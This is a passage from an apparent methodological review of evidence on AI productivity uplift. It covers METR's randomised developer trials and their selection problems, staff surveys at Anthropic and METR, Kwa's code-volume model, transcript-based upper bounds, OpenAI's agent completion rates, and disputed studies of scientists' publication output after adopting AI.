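Success with the latest model has risen by 19 points, from 69% to 88%. The group without AI improved by 5 points, which is the background trend. The old model's uplift grew from 14 points to 18, and since the model has not changed, the extra 4 points probably come from people using it better. Success was 10 points higher with the new model than with the old one among similar people in the same year.

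Only the last comparison is fully randomised. The other two compare people recruited in different years, who may differ in more than their experience with AI. The division also has the problem of joint effects described earlier, because skilled users might gain more from a new model than unskilled users. And it requires access to the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn by then.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting the scores of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. If AI's scores on the written parts of a task rise but novices using it do no better, the limit is probably in how people use its answers or in the physical work. Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups, which would let researchers compare people of similar skill in different years.

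The 33 guidelines published in May 2026 address several weaknesses of the existing trials. Under them, researchers should fix the model version, log who actually uses AI, and treat everyone as a member of their assigned group in the main analysis. The Active Site trial analysed participants by assigned group but did not fix the model version. Fixing the version makes a result easier to interpret and repeat, but people outside the trial may already have stopped using that model.

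The guidelines also recommend a P value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact. None of Active Site's comparisons of success or speed meets that standard. With a two-sided test at that level, the trial would have needed about 140 people in each group, instead of 75, to have the same chance of detecting even the large effect it was designed to find. Kelly and colleagues allow a looser threshold for direct replications, which gives researchers a reason to repeat an existing task rather than invent a new one. They also ask researchers to publish results in a form that others can combine, so several moderate-sized trials could together include enough participants.

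The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The METR post argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model adds little to it. That is true if the same people can use several models, but a separate group using an old model needs more participants. Recruiting a group without AI may also become harder if beginners start refusing to work without it, as some programmers already have.

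## Randomised trials of programmers working with AI

In early 2025, METR could still find experienced programmers who would do half of their work without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

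Each developer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

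The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

Because METR randomised tasks instead of people, each developer worked both with AI and without it during the same period. Anything that made them faster in general, such as growing experience, helped both kinds of task. METR also fixed the list of tasks before randomising them, so using AI could not inflate the number of tasks. In trials that count pull requests, a programmer with AI may split one change into two and appear to have done more.

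### How firm the slowdown was

The raw average times differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and his co-authors corrected for this with the equation log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F, where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 for tasks with AI and 0 for tasks without it, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The estimated effect, e^β − 1, is 19%. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome could not have influenced them.

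Developers reported their own times, but screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown, 25% compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks. METR also checked 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed and found that developers had used it in 3, too few to explain the result.

A bigger limitation is that the trial had 16 developers. The interval's lower limit was only 2%, and the interval widened somewhat when Becker and colleagues allowed for having drawn a different set of developers. The trial is therefore better evidence about these 16 people than about experienced developers in general.

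It also concerns a setting that did not suit the AI of the time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. In the recordings, checking and cleaning up its output took about 9% of their time on AI tasks. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best.

The one developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice helped. A second developer later told METR that he had under-reported his experience and belonged in the same category. With his tasks included, the speed-up fell to roughly zero.

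### What the developers believed

Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but the trial's estimate was a 19% increase. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists a 38% cut.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged how much AI changed those times, which is hard to learn from experience because someone who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Some also found working with AI less tiring and may have mistaken ease for speed. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

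Company surveys of speed-up depend on the same kind of judgement, so the trial is a good reason to distrust them. But it covered 16 people using early-2025 tools, so we can't use it to work out how much to subtract from an estimate made today.

### The repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among developers. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects provided data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results separately for the two groups.

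| Trial and developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the repeat include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI saved time. The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger. If we treat the +19% and −18% as independent estimates, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. But nobody randomised developers between the two periods, and the tasks, pay and willingness to take part had all changed along with the AI.

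METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but also calls this type of trial unreliable. Both can be true if the trials' errors mostly hide a speed-up, as METR believes. The size of the speed-up remains unknown.

### Why METR distrusted the result

More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One participant in the first trial had already warned METR that this would probably keep them out of another. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

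The developers who did take part became choosier about the tasks they submitted. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty without it. The 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not tasks, so it does not show how much work was missing.

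Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The estimated time saving depends on how many of those four the developer submits.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14.0 | 30% |
| Eight, with two of the four withheld | 16 | 12.4 | 22.5% |
| Six, with all four withheld | 12 | 10.8 | 10% |

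Randomisation can work perfectly in every row. The 10% is correct for the six submitted tasks, but it is a poor estimate of AI's effect on the developer's work as a whole.

Withholding tasks can also make AI seem less useful over a series of trials when it is becoming more useful. Suppose a better model saves 75% on the four tasks that suit AI, which raises the true saving on all ten from 30% to 36%. If the developer used to withhold two of those four tasks but now withholds all four, the measured saving falls from 22.5% to 10%.

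Coding agents also made it harder to record time accurately. Suppose a developer sets an agent to work on one task and spends the next hour on another. If she records an hour for each, she counts the same hour twice, and AI looks slower than it is. If she records only the five minutes she spent instructing the agent, the task seems to take almost no time, even if someone had to wait an hour for the result.

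Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the ones they finish are unusually short, which again makes AI look worse. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the completion times were not always for comparable work.

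### How much could the missing tasks matter?

METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound because developers withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. This argument depends on those expectations being roughly right, but developers' expectations in the first trial were badly wrong.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's data to examine whether such expectations were informative. The speed-up was 6% across all tasks, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The predictions seem to have been somewhat informative, though 12% is modest for tasks on which developers had expected to save so much time. If the withheld tasks were similar to these, leaving them out lowered METR's estimate by less than the developers would have guessed.

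This evidence is tentative. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not report margins of error. The cut-off also separates long tasks from short ones, since nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute task.

The differences between developers were larger. TFD estimated a speed-up of 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD made a rough correction for selection by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones were like those at the high end of the data. This raised the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI and does not offer the 20% as a best guess. It isn't an upper limit either, because people who refused to take part may gain more than anyone who agreed.

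### The disappearing control group

Other fields will probably have the same difficulty as they adopt AI. In the streptomycin trial, doctors could justify a control group partly because there wasn't enough of the drug for everyone. AI tools are widely available, so researchers usually have to persuade people to give up something they already use.

The people who still work without AI also become less typical. Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Among the quantitative researchers it surveyed, regular use of such agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. A trial that began in October would have had fewer non-users to recruit, and those who still didn't use agents may do work for which AI is less helpful. The trial could then find a much smaller effect than AI has on the profession as a whole.

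Even programmers who are willing to work without AI may now do so more slowly than if they had never used it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trin which 52 developers worked with or without AI. Using AI lowered their scores on a comprehension test, except when they asked it for explanations instead of having it do the work. This does not show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, but if they do, AI's measured speed-up will grow partly because they have become slower without it.

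### What the alternatives give up

METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. A developer who would refuse to give up AI for months might agree to a few days without it. But a few days is too short to observe how people's use of AI improves, or whether code written quickly causes extra work later.

Researchers could instead give everyone the same task, which would stop participants from withholding the work that suits AI best but would be less realistic than the original design. In an earlier trial by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers were 56% faster with AI at building a basic web server. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most programming and probably resembles examples in the AI's training data. The programmers also would not have had years of experience with the project, and such experience seems to have contributed to the slowdown in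 METR's first trial.

METR's November 2026 pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, and nobody had to work without AI. Participants all had to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose), so they could not choose an easier task. METR limited each person to eight hours of active human work, a measure better suited to agents that can run unattended. Similar trials could track progress from one model to the next, but measuring the total uplift would still require comparing one of those models with no AI.

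Another option is to randomise people, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could no longer withhold tasks to avoid having to do them by hand. But more of them would probably refuse to take part, because they would risk losing AI for all their work instead of half. The results would also be less precise, because METR's repeat would have compared two groups of about 28 people, one of which might have been faster by chance, whereas the original design compared tasks done by the same developer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that participants who know each other may share information, which could give the control group indirect help from AI. That would be hard to prevent in a team whose members review each other's code.

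Anthropic's trial randomised people, but gave them less reason to refuse to take part by offering a tool to non-users instead of taking one away from users. However, the control group could still get other AI tools, which contaminated the comparison.

Randomised trials of developers inside companies have not resolved the question either. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some found no significant change in the number of pull requests accepted into a project, while another found a significant rise. Some of the disagreement in the wider literature may arise because researchers measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across the studies they reviewed, though each study typically used only five.

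Without a trial, researchers can compare companies that adopted AI at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did this for 718 firms with a difference-in-differences design. It found that coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but that software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. METR's trials would have missed part of this added work, because they counted the time developers spent revising their own work but not their reviewers' time.

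Selection effects could bias the comparison between firms, because firms chose when to adopt AI. The comparison also needs firms that have not yet adopted AI, so it will become harder to repeat for the same reason that METR's trial did.

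## What staff estimates and usage records show

Programmers who refuse to work without AI will still answer survey questions about it, and their tools keep logs. METR and the AI companies have used both sources because they cost much less than trials. But neither includes a comparison group without AI, so someone has to estimate how the work would have gone without it.

### What people have to imagine

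To estimate how much faster they work with AI, people have to choose a set of tasks and guess how long those tasks would take without it. Uplift on new tasks, such as last week's work, is usually larger than uplift on old tasks, the work they did before AI. Last week's work is also easier to remember, and METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys overstate their gains because they think of their current tasks.

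Estimates of AI's speedup can also change when AI has not. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI does nothing for the other nine-tenths, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). If the academic spends a fifth of the week on websites the next year, the same calculation gives 6.8, though AI is no better and perhaps nobody needs the extra websites. People's use of AI does change this quickly. In a study of Claude Code sessions over seven months, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half.

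Another difficulty is that people have to remember how they worked before AI. The people in METR's 2026 survey had used AI for programming for an average of 19 months. Many were therefore comparing themselves with when they were less experienced, and may have credited AI with some of what they had learned since.

METR tried to avoid part of the problem by asking about value as well as speed. It asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire instead. METR expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because splitting one person's work among several people wastes some effort, but the answers did not clearly show this. A third question, about the fraction of their work's value, should have given the same uplift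 as the question about months, but it didn't. People seem to have reported a general impression rather than calculated a definite quantity.

### Four times or twice

The higher of the two best-known estimates comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff estimated their productivity with the model compared with having no AI at all. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. (A few huge answers affect a geometric mean less than they would an ordinary average.) According to METR, this was a poll of 130 people on Slack.

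Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what Anthropic meant by productivity. Taken literally, the fourfold figure implies that Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast. Anthropic cautioned that faster work on tasks does not speed up research by the same factor, partly because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

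In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with its previous model.

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median answers to the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

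METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views of it. METR also examined seven people who gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could find public work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew that developers in METR's first trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, which may have made the staff's estimates more accurate or just more cautious.

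The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap between 4 and 2, since METR's respondents gave a median of 3 when asked about speed and no more than 2 when asked about value. Anthropic's staff were also rating a model that most of METR's respondents probably didn't have. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's staff gain twice as much from AI as other technical workers.

Some surveys ask what people would give up to keep AI. The median person in METR's survey would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep it for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, mainly because employers get most of the benefit of faster work. In a survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*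 (2026). If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, the agents multiply each person's contribution by about 1.7. But this choice was also hypothetical, and a team that loses 40% of its people may lose less than 40% of its output.

### From eight times the code to twice the output

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this probably means an uplift of more than 2 times.

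Kwa's model splits a researcher's work into coding and everything else. It uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

value = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, uplift is M^β. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable, so with M = 8, uplift is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. If coding took a third of researchers' time, uplift would be 2, and if it took a quarter, uplift would be about 1.7.

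He then varied how easily coding can substitute for other work, which economists measure with a number called σ. In a Cobb-Douglas model, σ is fixed at 1.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

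Uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because the amount of code already reflects how researchers rearranged their time. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would have spent less of their time coding, so only an enormous speed-up could explain eight times the code. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because they would have spent more of their time on it.

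This stability is partly luck. For small changes in σ, the logarithm of uplift changes in proportion to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e² (about 7.4), and eight is close to that. If code had risen 30-fold, the three values of σ in the table would give uplifts of about 3.5, 5.5 and 8.5.

The argument depends most on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI. If β is one half, the amount of useful code must have grown at least fourfold for uplift to reach 2. Kwa's conclusion therefore holds if a third of today's code is worthless, but not if two-thirds is.

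AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval). If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which is Kwa's rough central estimate, useful code has risen 4.4-fold and uplift is 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. And some people may code more because it has become more fun.

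Nate Rush, another METR researcher, thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. He suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it might have very little value, leaving roughly 2.5 times as much useful code as before. That gives an uplift of 1.6 in Kwa's formula. Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, and he doubts that newer models write much longer code than earlier ones.

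The eightfold figure is a before-and-after comparison, so the model's estimate of AI's effect includes any other reason why people at Anthropic might merge more code than in 2021–24, such as better internal tools. Such background changes can't easily explain a threefold rise in about six months, but they might explain part of the earlier increase. Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because he assumed that AI does nothing for work other than coding. If AI speeds that work up by even 1.3 times, his estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

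His own best guess is about 2.5. An uplift near 2 seems plausible to me only as a rough reading of the code figures, which don't rule out a smaller one. Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests caution about counting code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180% after developers adopted successive AI tools up to autonomous agents, but the gains in finished software were much smaller.

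### An upper bound from transcripts

Amy Deng of METR (2026) studied records of AI use rather than the amount of code produced. She collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff generated in January 2026. To estimate the time each person spent with AI, she divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. GPT-5 then read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand.

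Dividing the second time by the first gave savings of between 1.5 and 13 times, depending on the person. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on each person's uplift, for several reasons:

- People use Claude Code where they expect it to help. Someone who is four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has done 20 hours' work in eight, an overall gain of 2.5 times.
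- Some of the work would not have happened without AI. For one staff member, such work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests.
- GPT-5 probably overestimated the time needed by hand. Deng had 34 human estimates to check it against, and it gave the longer time in most cases.

The ten-minute windows may also push the result up, because someone who types one message and then reads the answer for half an hour adds only ten minutes to the total. When Deng asked several staff for their own estimates, all were lower than the one from the transcripts.

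The bound is soft because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI, which might have saved even more time. It is also too loose to be very informative about the person at the top of the range, who usually had more than two agents running at once, though it is much more informative about the person at 1.5. A bound of 13 rules out a 50-fold uplift but is compatible with an uplift of 2.

The research group Epoch AI applied a similar method to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It found a small but growing fraction of days on which a single contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody can do that much in a day by hand, but code added on one day may represent several days' work.

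### From conversations to the whole economy

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Tamkin and McCrory, extended this approach to the American economy. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimated how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

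METR summarises the next step as 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177, or a productivity gain of roughly 17%. Here 0.11 is the approximate share of the economy's work, weighted by wages, for which people regularly use Claude, and 5 is the speed-up. The logarithm comes from assuming that people keep dividing their time between kinds of task as before. Tamkin and McCrory spread the gain over ten years, as 1.8% a year, assuming that the whole economy would adopt AI in that time but that AI would not improve. They offered the result as an exercise, not a forecast, and it is not an observed gain.

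Claude's estimates could not include the time people spent checking or rewriting its answers after a conversation, so the 80% figure is probably too high. The estimates are also imprecise. On 1,000 software tasks with known durations, the correlation between estimated and actual times (both in logarithms) was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. The developers knew the code, while Claude had only each task's title and description.

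METR mainly objects that the 11% describes broad groups of tasks, while the fivefold speed-up comes from particular requests within them. Suppose a translator spends nine hours a week on contracts and one hour on short emails. AI speeds up the emails fivefold but doesn't help with the contracts. The chatbot's records contain only the emails, so an analyst sees a fivefold speed-up in "translation" and concludes that ten hours of work now takes two. It actually takes 9.2 hours, a speed-up of about 9%.

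The translator may then start on emails that nobody would have bothered to translate before. Total translation time could stay at ten hours, and the records would still show a fivefold speed-up, however little the extra emails were worth. METR concludes that if people shift enough towards requests that AI handles well, the records could show a speed-up of any size with almost no gain in value. Using work patterns from before AI would normally make the 17% too low, but METR thinks this shift within groups probably makes it too high.

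### Why a completion rate is not a speed-up

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the work its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Suppose a researcher gives an agent 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand, or 300 hours in total. The researcher has to brief the agent and check its work on every task, and then do the failed tasks from scratch.

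| Completed without help | Time to brief and check each task | Researcher's total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 15 minutes | 256 | 1.2 times |
| 46% | 15 minutes | 187 | 1.6 times |
| 46% | 1 hour | 262 | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 1½ hours | 312 | slightly slower |

Doubling the completion rate does not double the speed, and work can slow down even at a rate of 46%. The completion rate can also understate the benefit. If each failed attempt at least halves the work left to do, the total in the second row falls to 106 hours, a speed-up of 2.8 times. OpenAI noted in an earlier report, from September 2026, that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Those successes may have saved time, but they don't count as completed without help.

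The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a team delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring from a quarter to a half, its overall rate would rise from 39% to 52% even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them more, which would lower the rate.

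OpenAI's other records have similar problems. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025. More computing power would allow more experiments even if nobody used an agent.

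### Making better use of the same records

An estimate that is too high can still show change, provided the error stays about the same size. If AI always makes code 1.8 times as long as it should be, that factor cancels out when Kwa compares one quarter with the next. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027 with what they report then. That would be better evidence of a trend than their recollections of 2025.

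Researchers who use an AI model to judge transcripts need to keep the same model or run the new one on the old transcripts too. Otherwise, changing the judge changes how the data are recorded, which could look like a change in uplift. Tamkin and McCrory found that the newer of two Claude models gave time estimates that correlated better with actual times, so the choice of judge affects the results.

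Usage records are most reliable for showing where people use AI. OpenAI's records show that agents' work spread during 2026 from writing code to technical help and monitoring, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of it. Posts declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask colleagues for technical help. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over those questions, so agents were probably answering many of them.

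METR has suggested asking people in surveys how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them. This would give people a reason to name an honest price. If researchers randomly chose who lost access among those willing to sell it, they could also compare the work of people who lost AI with the work of those who kept it.

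## Publication records of scientists who adopt AI

Publication records cover millions of scientists over decades, so they show how productive people were before they had AI, which surveys and usage logs seldom do. But they don't record who used AI, and researchers have to infer that from the papers. A detector has more chances to find signs of AI when a scientist writes more papers, so prolific scientists can look like AI users even if AI didn't increase their output.

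### Preprints with signs of AI writing

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from the repositories arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

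To detect AI writing, they took abstracts from before ChatGPT, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They used the differences to estimate what fraction of a later abstract's sentences AI had written or changed. They counted a paper posted after December 2022 as AI-assisted if the estimate for its abstract was above 10%.

Starting in January 2022, Kusumegi and his co-authors tracked the monthly output of 168,553 authors who had each posted at least four papers in 2018–21. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first flagged paper onward, and used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with authors who never had a flagged paper. They left out papers about AI itself because that field was booming anyway. Including those papers raised the estimated gain on arXiv from 36% to 48%.

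After scientists adopted AI, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. The estimate was positive in all 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors. The ranking of the repositories depends on the model. A simpler one gave 0.83 extra papers a year on arXiv, 0.66 on bioRxiv and 0.55 on SSRN, or about 35%, 40% and 30% of the average author's 2022 output in each repository.

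Gains were larger for scientists likely to find writing in English harder. On bioRxiv, they were 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This gap is consistent with AI making it easier to write in a second language. Because of a problem with the adoption date, it might also reflect how often the detector flags each group's papers.

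### How the adoption date can create a rise

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from the first flagged paper makes output seem to rise even if AI has no effect. Suppose a physicist posts one paper a month on average, and a detector flags a fifth of all papers at random. The month before her first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper, so it is more likely than usual to be a slow month. If her monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, that month averages 0.8 papers. The months after the first flag have no such restriction and average one paper, so her output seems to rise by 25%.

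In simulations with no real effect, this way of dating adoption produced a statistically significant gain in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when the dates were random. Renault and his co-authors then rebuilt the arXiv study from public records, replacing the AI detector with rules that could not detect AI use. The table gives the average rise in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

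| What counted as a "flag" | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| The AI detector | 36 |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" | 37 |
| Papers chosen at random | 30 |
| The AI detector, applied to 2020–22 | 11 |

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the artefact is real but too small to explain their result. The artefact grows with the share of papers flagged. Randomly flagging 10%, 20% and 30% of papers gave rises of 16, 31 and 44, which average to the 30 in the table. Their detector flags 14.7% of papers, and randomly flagging that share would give a rise of about 23, nearly two-thirds of the original 36.

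Kusumegi and colleagues argue that even this overstates the artefact, because if AI users really do write more papers, they will be randomly flagged more often, and the estimated artefact will include part of the true effect. A formula that Renault's team derived for a simplified case gives 16 log points at this rate. The artefact may therefore account for between just under half and two-thirds of the original estimate, which is hard to reconcile with the reply's description of it as small relative to the association.

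The two teams also disagree about why the gain shrinks when the detector's cut-off is stricter. Raising the cut-off from 10% to 50% reduces the gain from 36% to 20% on arXiv and from 53% to 16% on bioRxiv. Kusumegi and colleagues suggested that a strict cut-off misses light users of AI and puts them in the comparison group. Renault and colleagues answer that a strict cut-off flags fewer papers, which makes the artefact smaller. Kusumegi and colleagues also tried excluding authors with borderline papers, and the arXiv gain stayed at 37.5%. But under that rule no paper before adoption could score above 10%, so the artefact would return to its full size.

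The reply offers better evidence in several new comparisons designed to remove or offset the artefact:

| Comparison | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Excess over random flags at the same rate | about 13% |
| Authors flagged in 2023: early 2024 against early 2022 | 17.3% |
| Adopters against a group that includes later adopters | about 7% |

With the stricter detector, the excess over random flags grew to about 20%, as we would expect if the detector was picking up real AI use. The 17.3% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so it includes any background trend in how much people post. Kusumegi and colleagues call the 7% estimate a lower bound because some of the comparison group later adopted AI and may have benefited too.

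The estimate is a lower bound on the association, not on AI's effect. A scientist might take up AI just as a large project starts to yield papers, and the extra papers would then count as a gain from AI. When Kusumegi and colleagues ran the new comparisons on data from before ChatGPT, they found no gain. This is good evidence against a purely mechanical artefact, but it cannot rule out that ambitious people are more likely to adopt AI, because nobody could choose to use ChatGPT in 2021. The reply states that none of its estimates is causal. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, also concludes that the original design does not identify AI's benefit, though this does not show that there is none.

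### Scientists whose research uses AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) reports the largest gap between AI users and other scientists. The team trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI as a research method, such as a neural network that reads medical scans. They found 310,957 such papers (0.75%) among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists with at least one such paper published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations.

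Most of these papers appeared before ChatGPT. The methods counted as AI include principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. The threefold gap is therefore weak evidence about the effects of chatbots or coding agents.

The comparison is also between different people. If AI papers were distributed at random across science, a scientist with 5 papers would have about a 4% chance of having written one, and a scientist with 50 would have a 31% chance, so scientists with an AI paper would be more prolific on average even if AI made no difference. They may also work in richer laboratories and faster-growing fields. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, who ran a separate study of social scientists, point out that an earlier version of Hao's paper, which found that AI scientists published 67% more papers, compared simple averages without adjusting for year, field or the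 researchers' characteristics.

Hao and colleagues tried to control for selection by matching. They compared scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with others who had done about equally well until then but never used AI. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.6% more papers a year and received 24% more citations. AI users had published three times as many papers in the unmatched comparison. The two comparisons cover different groups and career stages, but the much smaller gap after matching suggests that most of the original gap comes from differences in which scientists use AI.

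Hao and colleagues conclude from the matching that AI itself contributes to the advantage, though they say they cannot fully establish causation. Two scientists with the same record after three years can still differ in ambition, and one may have just joined a better laboratory. Matching on the number of early papers also does not ensure that their output was growing at the same rate.

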